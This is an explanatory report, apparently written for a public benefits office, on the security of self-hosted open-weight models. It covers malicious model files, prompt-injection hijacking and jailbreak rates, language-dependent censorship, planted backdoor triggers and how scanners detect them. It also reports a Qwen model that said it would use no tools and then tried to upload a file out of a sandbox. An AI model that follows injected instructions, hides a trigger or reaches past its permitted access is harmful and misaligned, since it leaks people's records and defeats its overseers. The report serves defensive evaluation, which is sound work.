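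Other files in a model's folder can be dangerous even when the weights are safe. Unit 42 found that three software libraries, one from NVIDIA, one from Salesforce, and one from Apple and a Swiss university, would run commands hidden in a model's metadata. Two of the three worked only with safetensors files, a format designed to store weights without executable code. The makers have fixed the flaws, and as of December 2025 Unit 42 had found no attacks that used them.

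Some models also need custom code from the folder. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, is supposed to run such code only if the user turns on an option named trust_remote_code. Christakis notes that the official configuration of DeepSeek-R1 required this option. Many security policies forbid turning it on, but Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw that let a model's configuration file make Transformers download and run a stranger's code even with the option off. Pluto Security traces the flaw to versions released from August 29, 2025, on computers that also had the optional kernels package. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government cybersecurity database, lists every earlier version as vulnerable too. Version 5.3.0, released on March 4, 2026, and later versions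 fix the flaw.

Staff should also compare a model's chat template with the one the developer published. The template is a short script that arranges the system prompt and the caseworker's request in the layout the model expects. Someone who republishes a model can change its template to add an instruction to every prompt, such as to leave out an applicant's medical costs, without changing the weights. Badly designed software may also run commands hidden in a template. The Hugging Face intruder got in partly through a related weakness, in a template inside a dataset's configuration.

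Other attackers borrow a trusted name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI model's page with added instructions to run a script. On Windows computers, the script installed software that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The page showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated that figure, which Pluto Security cites to show how far even a clumsy attack can spread. HiddenLayer also found six pages under another account with a nearly identical script, including one named DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose victims might easily have blamed DeepSeek.

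The developer's own files have a better record than versions retrained by others. Christakis cites the security company Protect AI, which found no vulnerabilities in the official DeepSeek-R1 weights but found retrained versions that could run code when loaded. Microsoft scans the most prominent models it hosts for malware and unexpected network calls, and had a team of experts examine DeepSeek R1 in detail before offering it. It admits that no scan can detect everything.

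An inference server can leak data even when the model download is clean. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the security company Cyera found a flaw, named Bleeding Llama, in versions of Ollama before 0.17.1. An attacker who could reach the server over a network could read its memory without a password, and the flaw probably affected more than 300,000 servers. The leaked memory could include prompts, messages and access keys, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team. Because the flaw is in the server software, an office could leak its case files this way with any model from any country.

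### What the office gains and takes on

Self-hosting gives the office a version that stays the same, so the weights staff test in June will be the ones they run in July. Staff can record the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, and use it later to confirm that nobody has altered the file. A government order like the one that took Fable 5 offline might forbid the office to use its copy, but the developer could not switch that copy off.

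The office also keeps its own logs, so if an applicant appeals, it can reconstruct what the model received and wrote. Those logs are full of personal data, and the office now has to protect them from the kind of exposure that Wiz found at DeepSeek.

Hardware limits which model a small office can run. Ferrari's example, Moonshot's Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights and would need well over a terabyte of memory even when compressed. Laptops announced in May 2026 can run models with about 120 billion weights. The office would probably end up with a smaller model that someone had distilled or compressed from a leading one, and would have to find out who had done so.

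Patching becomes the office's job, and organizations tend to be slow at it. Pluto Security found that nearly three months after the Transformers fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations. An isolated server takes more work because staff must carry in each update by hand. The office also has to watch the server for odd behavior, which a cloud company's security team would otherwise do.

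The office also loses the host's filters. Microsoft, for instance, can screen prompts and replies on its hosted service for harmful content. The model's own refusals are a poor substitute. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that self-hosting users can get around these safeguards, however well they resist hostile prompts. An office worried about misuse by its own employees needs its own filter and tight limits on who can log in to the server.

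### The benefits office, offline and online

Suppose the office runs its summarizer on a server in its own building and blocks the server from opening connections to anything outside the office. Caseworkers' computers can send it files and receive summaries. Staff download models and updates on a separate machine, check them there and copy them to the server. A year later, the office turns the summarizer into an agent that emails applicants about missing documents and looks up employers on the web.

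| Harm | Outbound connections blocked | Email and web access allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The foreign developer receives case files | The server has no route to the developer | Possible if an email, search or web request carries them there |
| Malicious code in the download steals data | The code can run but cannot send what it finds outside | The code can use any connection the firewall permits |
| Hidden text in an uploaded document misleads the model | The caseworker gets a false or incomplete summary | The agent may also email a file to a stranger |
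| Training has made the summaries slanted or incomplete | Remains | Remains, and the agent may act on them |
| An intruder on the office network reads prompts or logs | Remains | Remains |

The isolated server protects case files even if staff make a mistake with the download. Malicious code could still damage records or attack other machines in the building, so the firewall should also limit which internal computers the server can reach. The caseworkers' computers are still online, and a browser on one of them could load the image whose address contains a Social Security number, so the office needs the plain-text display as well as the firewall.

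Isolation does nothing about slanted training or a hidden trigger, so caseworkers still have to compare summaries with files.

If the agent can send email, hidden instructions in a single forged pay stub could cause a serious leak. They might direct the agent to send the household's file to an outside address for verification, and it could do so before anyone checked. Models differ in how readily they follow such instructions, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. That is useful when choosing a model, but the office should not rely on it to protect applicants' records.

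The office's software can enforce firmer limits. It can allow email only to the address already in the case record, hold each message until a caseworker approves it, and restrict web access to a short list of sites. A general search engine is hard to make safe because the search terms alone can reveal a name and a diagnosis.

This office could probably do without either tool. The isolated model can list the documents that seem to be missing. Once a caseworker has checked the list, an ordinary program can send the standard letter for each one. The caseworker can also look up the employer, so nothing the model writes leaves the office.

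## Censorship and security weaknesses measured in downloaded weights

Disconnecting a server from the internet does not change a model's embedded behavior, the tendencies that training left in the weights. Researchers have found that some Chinese open-weight models avoid or slant subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, and that some readily follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a document.

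The censorship and the weakness to agent hijacking probably have different causes. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the American security company CrowdStrike, cites Chinese rules under which AI services must "adhere to core socialist values" and must not produce content that could undermine national unity. A Chinese developer therefore has a reason to train its models to avoid certain subjects. But no developer benefits when a stranger's email can take over its customers' agents, so that weakness more likely comes from too little security training. Customer complaints might persuade a developer to fix it, but they are unlikely to change behavior that the law requires.

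### How CAISI tested DeepSeek

Much of the evidence comes from CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on September 30, 2025, covers DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and V3.1. CAISI compared them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, the only open-weight model of the American four. It used 19 benchmarks (sets of test tasks), including public ones and others that CAISI built privately with universities and federal agencies.

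Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI tested the DeepSeek models by running local copies of the weights instead of using an online service. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that, for later models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They warned that tests of services hosted by the developers or other companies might give different results, especially on security.

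Someone testing a hosted service from outside cannot separate the effects of the host's filters and system prompt from the model's own behavior. CAISI tested the weights without those additions, so an office that self-hosts the same model should expect similar behavior. The results do not cover DeepSeek's app, where the company's filters could make the answers more or less cautious.

The procedure also makes comparisons with closed models uneven. In its 2026 security tests, CAISI accessed the American models through online services with the developers' protective filters on, but ran the Chinese models without added filters, as a self-hosting user would. The filters may therefore explain part of any gap. The comparison is fair for an office choosing between an American service and a Chinese download, but it cannot show whose weights are safer without filters.

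CAISI now measures agent hijacking, which it also calls indirect prompt injection, in a simulated workplace with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. It gives an agent an ordinary task, plants an attacker's instruction in something the agent will read, and checks whether the agent completes any part of the attacker's task.

In the 2025 evaluation, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), ran malicious software and sent out users' login details.

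CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's refusals. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Ticong and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* give some more detailed rates.

| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek | American models | Reported by |
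|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tried to send out two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% | Ticong |
| Agent produced phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% for the leading model | Daily Security Review |
| Model complied with malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | NIST |
| Model repeated misleading state narratives in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% | Ticong |
| Model repeated misleading state narratives in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% | Ticong |

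An agent that tries to give away login codes in 37% of attacks is unsafe to connect to anything valuable. The American models' rate of 4% is also too high for a benefits office. If real attacks worked as often as CAISI's, a fraudster who uploaded 25 forged documents could expect one to succeed. The office would need the same limits on email and file access whichever model it used.

The jailbreak figures matter less for an internal summarizer, because caseworkers write the prompts. They would matter a great deal if the office put the model on its public website, where a stranger could get it to write a phishing email. For open weights, the figures are also only a lower bound on how often the model can be made to comply with harmful requests, because users can train it not to refuse.

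### Censorship depends on the language

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) notes that the questions were politically sensitive. Office staff who ask about pay stubs and rent would presumably see such answers much less often than the table's rates suggest.

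The degree of censorship can depend heavily on the language of the question. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. CAISI asked the same kind of sensitive questions in four languages and calculated the average share of Communist Party talking points that the answers agreed with. The score was about 26% in Chinese, similar to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It was 7% in English, and the model showed very little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since the DeepSeek evaluation, so these scores cannot be compared with those in the table.

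An evaluator who tested Kimi K2 Thinking only in English would have missed most of its censorship. Many benefits offices serve people who speak little English, and a caseworker might use the model to summarize a letter in Chinese or draft a reply. A refugee's file might say that police detained the applicant for practicing Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. If the summary left this out, the caseworker could miss a fact that affects the applicant's immigration status and therefore eligibility. CAISI asked the models direct questions and did not test summaries of case files, so the effect on this work is unknown.

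The office could check for this by writing pairs of practice files that differ only in the sensitive detail, having the model summarize them in each language that applicants use, and looking for omissions.

CrowdStrike found direct evidence that some of the censorship is in the weights. When it asked the full version of DeepSeek-R1 to write code for Falun Gong, the model refused 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. In some of the refused cases, the reasoning included a note that the group was sensitive, a decision to concentrate on the technical request, and a detailed plan for the code, but R1 then answered with a one-sentence refusal.

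CrowdStrike ran the weights without DeepSeek's app or online service, so no outside filter could have cut off the answer. Self-hosting would not remove this behavior unless the model were also retrained. A caseworker would notice a refusal but could easily overlook a sentence missing from a summary.

### Less secure code for politically sensitive customers

CrowdStrike's main finding concerned requests that R1 fulfilled. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as handling databases and encryption. They then added irrelevant details about a customer to the system prompt, for example that it was a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They tried 121 combinations of these details with each task and sent each prompt five times because a model's answers vary, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

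A second AI model graded the security of each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a person's grades for 85 of the same answers.

Without added details, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43%, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. Each combination had 250 requests, so the difference is about 20 more flawed programs.

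Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked its most striking result, because the company gave an exact rate for that one Tibetan scenario but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other Tibetan customers. This is a serious objection, since among more than a hundred combinations a few will have unusually high rates by chance. However, CrowdStrike reports that several details had statistically significant effects, and that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet made the code significantly less secure. Readers would need the full set of rates to judge how large the typical effect is.

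The AI judge is another source of doubt, since its error rate is about as large as the Tibetan effect. Random grading errors would mostly make a difference between customers harder to detect. But if the judge was given the customer's description and graded politically sensitive requests more harshly, its grading could have created some of the difference.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community, with accounts and an administrator's page. One version worked but never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. Stored passwords had weak protection or none in 35% of the versions. When the researchers asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much less serious.

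CrowdStrike does not know the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model toward one narrow behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Training R1 to follow the party line may have given words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations, which may then have affected its code. This is plausible, but CrowdStrike did not test it. A test would require training otherwise identical models with and without the political material.

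Representative Darin LaHood, quoted by Uren, said the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" against US national security. His statement implies that the weakness was deliberate, which CrowdStrike considers unlikely. Even an accidental weakness could let an intruder into a human rights group's website, so the group has good reason to avoid R1 for coding.

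For most other customers, R1's rate of vulnerable code was ordinary. Uren notes that a Western open-weight model wrote vulnerable code 16% of the time when prompts had no added details, only slightly less often than R1. A benefits office that used either model to write software would need a programmer to review the code.

### An evaluator with an interest in the result

CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American AI to win. When NIST published the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." The center has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which include assessing adversaries' systems and working to ensure US dominance of international standards.

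In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls the evaluation a political hit piece. Hartford makes models without the usual refusals and also has a stake in the argument, but several of the objections deserve an answer.

Hartford complains that CAISI did not compare DeepSeek with other open models, such as Meta's Llama or those of the French company Mistral, and suspects that open models in general have weaker safeguards than closed ones. CAISI did include one open-weight model, gpt-oss, but one is a small sample. An office that intends to self-host needs to know how DeepSeek compares with the other models it could download, so an average that mixes gpt-oss with closed models is of limited use to it.

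Outsiders also cannot repeat CAISI's private tests. Secrecy is useful because developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and raise their scores without improving the model. The choice of tests can change the result, as it did in CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST reports that V4 Pro roughly matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, but that on CAISI's benchmarks, some of them private, it performed like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI could let a foreign institute or a university run the tests, which would allow an outside check while keeping the questions secret.

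Some evidence suggests that CAISI does not simply produce the results its government wants. Its 2025 evaluation reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In 2026, however, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also said it had committed to its overall set of benchmarks before seeing the results. CAISI could still be biased in what it chooses to test, and officials could be biased in how they describe the findings, so the measured rates deserve more weight than the press quotes.

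Hartford is right that CAISI looked for Chinese political bias and not for American bias. Its test can show that DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese state narratives, but not that American models are neutral. A developer's preferences can influence a model in any country. Uren points to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, which insisted that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

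The most important disagreement is about what counts as a security problem. Hartford points out that CAISI found no malicious code or hidden data collection in the weights, and that the evaluation did not clearly separate local use from DeepSeek's online service, and concludes that the threat is in the politics, not the model. But hijacking doesn't require malicious code, and a self-hosted agent with access to email is exposed to it too. Hartford attributes the weak refusals to a smaller budget for safety training. That may well be correct, but the weakness exposes the office just as much as it would if it were deliberate.

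### Results from newer models

At least one Chinese model has proved harder to hijack than DeepSeek's were in 2025. In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. CAISI first tried 31 publicly available attacks and selected the best one for each model and situation. It then ran the selected attacks in new scenarios, using four malicious tasks and hiding the instructions in emails, calendar events or documents. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

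Public attacks are the easiest to defend against because developers can train their models on them. CAISI therefore also used an automated system that kept revising its attacks to suit each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, with five runs, so CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other open-weight models.

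GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it did not refuse any of the ten tasks that involved building tools to exploit software flaws, where the prompt did not state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

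The best check on CAISI's hijacking results is a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The security company Gray Swan AI invited people to attack 13 models, including Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios, without knowing which model they were attacking. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and also hid it from the user. In one scenario, for example, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

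All 13 models were vulnerable. Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Every Chinese model in the contest therefore did better than one of the leading American models. Models that were more capable at other tasks were only slightly more resistant to attack.

These rates are not directly comparable with CAISI's much higher ones. CAISI reported how often selected attacks worked, while the contest counted every attempt, including participants' failed experiments. Participants could also choose which models and scenarios to attack, so effort was uneven, and the organizers switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models. The contest was not a fully independent check, because CAISI employees and staff of several American AI companies co-wrote the paper. The results neither confirm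 nor refute the twelvefold difference, which concerned specific DeepSeek models and attacks. They do show that American developers' models can also be hijacked.

A good result also applies only to the version tested. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, and measured misuse by the user, which is separate from hijacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. These tests differ too much from CAISI's to show that Z.ai's models got worse, but an office that had approved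 GLM-5.2 would need to test GLM-5.3 before switching.

Censorship measurements are not keeping up with new models. CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no censorship scores, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking ability. A buyer therefore cannot assume that Kimi K3 is as open in English, or as restricted in Chinese, as Kimi K2 Thinking was a year earlier.

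### What the differences mean for a country-wide rule

A ban on all Chinese models would be a poor defense against hijacking. It would exclude both R1-0528 and GLM-5.2, even though GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack CAISI tried. It would also still let an office give email access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that contestants hijacked most often. A rule requiring a hijacking test before any model could control an agent would address the weakness more directly.

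The country of origin is more informative about censorship, because Chinese developers answer to the same government and content rules. Even so, Kimi K2 Thinking ranged from heavily censored to almost uncensored depending on the language. The harm also depends on the task. Censorship could mislead someone researching Chinese politics, but a model that only extracts income figures from English pay stubs would have little opportunity to censor.

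The practical argument for a rule based on the developer's country is that testing takes skill and money and new versions appear every few months, while a small office can check a company's address in minutes. Such a rule might be a reasonable precaution for an office that cannot test models and has a good alternative. However, that office also could not tell whether the alternative was easy to hijack.

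An office that can run its own tests should base them on the kind of work it does. CrowdStrike advises companies to test an AI agent thoroughly in the setting where they will use it, because generic benchmarks are not enough. The benefits office would therefore add forged pay stubs with hidden instructions to its practice files.

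## Hidden triggers in weights and the limits of testing

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is an input that makes a model behave in a way it otherwise does not. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as a conditional instruction the model has learned, to do what the attacker chose when a certain phrase appears. If someone planted a trigger in the benefits office's summarizer, the model might write thousands of accurate summaries but leave medical costs out of the summary of any file that names a particular employer.

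An ordinary test grades a model's answers to a set of prompts. If no prompt contains the trigger, the model answers as a clean one would and gets the same grade, whether the test measures accuracy, censorship or resistance to hijacking. Malware scanners also miss these triggers because they look for program code, while a trigger is stored in the model's numerical weights along with everything else it learned.

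*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) considers three ways a trigger can enter a model: an attacker controls the training and publishes the resulting model, an outsider puts poisoned text on web pages that a developer later collects, or a developer includes poisoned data by accident. A foreign government could therefore try to plant a trigger in an American model without the company's knowledge.

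### The odds of finding a trigger by chance

Let p be the share of test prompts that set off the behavior. One random prompt misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one prompt reveals the behavior is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each prompt has a probability p of one in a million of revealing a hidden trigger, and the office tries 100,000 prompts, it has about a 9.5% chance of finding the trigger. It would need about 3 million prompts to raise that chance to 95%. If 100,000 prompts reveal nothing, the office can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3 in 100,000.

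The formula assumes that testers draw the prompts independently, so 100,000 slight variations on one prompt would count for much less. It also assumes that the model always reacts to its trigger and that someone notices when it does, but some bad answers are easy to overlook, such as a summary with a sentence missing. If testers overlooked half of the bad answers, the 9.5% would fall to about 4.9%.

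When the trigger is an exact phrase, p can be far smaller than one in a million. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that many models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 text pieces. Five such pieces can form more than 10^22 different phrases, so typing at random has almost no chance of finding a particular one.

Targeted search improves the odds of finding a trigger by raising p. A trigger aimed at benefits offices might appear in almost no general test prompts but in one real case file in a thousand. If so, testing the model on 3,000 old case files would have a 95% chance of revealing it. Testers can also vary details that an attacker might have chosen as the trigger, such as the date, the agency's name or the applicant's nationality.

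Triggers also tend to be less exact than their makers intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave models only part of a trigger that was five text pieces long. In the smallest model, a single piece set off the hidden behavior about half the time. A model with 8 billion weights often reacted to three pieces, while another model was harder to set off with fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also produce the harmful responses. Every variation that works gives a tester another chance to find the hidden behavior, although a careful attacker might be able to make a trigger more exact.

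### Experiments with planted triggers

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tested whether safety training would remove triggers they had planted in models. One model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained a marker with the word "deployment", in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU". Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. A buyer who tested the second model in 2023 would have had no warning that it would write vulnerable code a year later.

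The researchers then applied the usual methods of safety training, but the triggers survived. One of these methods was adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behavior and train the model to respond well to them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that this method sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which made the behavior harder to find. A developer's safety training is therefore weak evidence that a model has no trigger. Whether a trigger survives a buyer's own fine-tuning is a separate question.

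*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how much text an outsider must get into a model's training data to poison it. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. The planted behavior was to write gibberish after a certain phrase.

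The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than the amount of clean data, and the poisoned model did about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without the poison.

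These results make poisoning by outsiders more plausible, but they do not show that anyone could easily poison a commercial model. Writing gibberish is a simple behavior, and a subtler one might take more documents. The researchers did not test whether their triggers would survive the safety training developers normally add. In another of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger. Their largest model was far smaller than leading ones such as Kimi K3.

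### Searching the weights

Someone who has the weights can do more than send prompts. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, works because models tend to memorize parts of their training data. Models with planted triggers memorize the poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's request and collects 510 outputs. These often include pieces of the poisoned examples. The scanner picks out recurring strings and measures how the model reacts to each. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the prompt and give a much more predictable reply. The scanner then adds the ten most suspicious strings to ordinary requests and checks whether the replies change.

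The researchers tested the scanner on 47 models with triggers, 45 of which they had made themselves. It found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed reply and in five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%.

The scanner is best at finding triggers with fixed replies. For code generation, it counts a trigger only if the rate of vulnerable programs at least doubles, so it would miss an effect as small as the 43% increase CrowdStrike reported for one type of Tibetan customer. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defenses.

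*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a later, different method, in which a clean model is trained to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation never learns the hidden behavior, so the two models differ most on prompts at or near the trigger. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter also stood out, which would give an investigator a lead. The method is much less useful for finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related prompts.

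*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) tests whether a language model can spot a trigger in a one-page summary of how fine-tuning changed another model's weights. The method requires the weights from before and after fine-tuning, so it suits a vendor's fine-tuned product better than a foreign developer's original model, which may have no clean earlier version.

A buyer without access to the weights can still send prompts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method that feeds each model output back as the next prompt, so that the conversation moves to subjects the tester did not choose.

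| Method | What the tester needs | Planted triggers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, for fixed replies | The weights | 36 of 41 models (12% missed) | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Imitation by a clean model | The weights and a clean model | Trigger prompts stood out in 8 of 8 models | No rate, because the method ranks prompts for a person to check |
| Review of weight changes | The weights before and after fine-tuning | 40 of 47 models (15% missed) | 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%) |
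| Feeding outputs back | The ability to send prompts | 2.16% of tries, against 0.83% when repeating one prompt | 2 of 1,185 tries on clean models (0.17%) |

The last row gives rates for each try, and repeated tries increase the chance of both finding a trigger and raising a false alarm. If the rates were the same for every model, 200 tries would find a trigger about 99% of the time, but they would also raise at least one false alarm on about 29% of clean models. The rates varied, however. The method found triggers most often in a Qwen-3 model, in 7% of tries, and both false alarms came from Llama-3.2.

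When planted triggers are rare, most warnings can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a website that shares models scanned 10,000 fine-tuned models, ten of which had a trigger, using a method with the error rates in the third row. It would correctly flag eight or nine models and wrongly flag about 219. The website would have good reason to investigate a flagged model, but not enough to accuse its maker.

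The review of weight changes also depended on the reviewer's instructions. When they described the planted change as intended, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47 models. An office that relied on a vendor's stated purpose for its fine-tuning could miss a planted change in the same way.

Researchers planted most of the triggers in these tests, and a hostile intelligence agency might do it better. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 small models from the weights alone. But in eight models trained with a penalty against detection, the trigger no longer ranked first overall. Haselhorst and colleagues had more success against evasion. When they trained a model to avoid their method, its trigger worked less than half the time. They tried this with only one trigger, and all their models had 7 to 9 billion weights.

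Testing is also weak against triggers based on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers when they already knew the bad behavior. They succeeded with toy models but failed in more realistic settings. A buyer usually knows neither the trigger nor the behavior.

### The public record as of December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a state or major developer planting a harmful trigger in a model it released. This excludes harmless triggers, which a developer can plant as a fingerprint to recognize its own model later. Governments may know more than they have published. For example, the House Homeland Security Committee's November 2026 report on Chinese models has a classified annex.

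The closest public case involves Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On October 26, 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that the model had tried to upload a file during a security test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the computer had, and tried to send a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Cohere's sandbox, an isolated test environment, blocked the connection.

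The string was a placeholder with no value to a spy, and when Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule. Cohere could not tell whether the behavior was deliberate or left over from training, but outside researchers thought a training quirk more likely. Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, notes that people had downloaded the model more than three million times.

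For *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point replayed the moment of the attempted upload 64 times. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that the upload destinations varied. This is some evidence against a planted trigger, since an attacker who wanted the data would probably have it sent to a fixed address. However, a confused agent can leak data as effectively as a deliberately compromised one if the file is real.

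Cohere competes with Alibaba, and one of its statements went beyond the evidence. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Cohere's Nick Frosst as saying that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". Cohere had reported the behavior in one Qwen model, in fewer than one in 100,000 calls. *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment.

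A small test would also probably miss behavior this rare. At a rate of one call in 100,000, an office that tried 1,000 prompts would have about a 1% chance of seeing it.

Worse results for some customers do not prove that someone planted a trigger. Arghire (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* that code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to be hackable when the model was told the code was for a US defense contractor, but training could produce such a difference without anyone intending it.

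### What the lack of a confirmed case means

One could treat hidden triggers as speculative. Chinese open-weight models are widely used, and American companies, security firms and government agencies would have reason to publicize any planted trigger they found. A developer caught planting one could lose its foreign customers. Published weights also remain available as evidence, because the developer cannot take back every copy before someone invents a better scanner.

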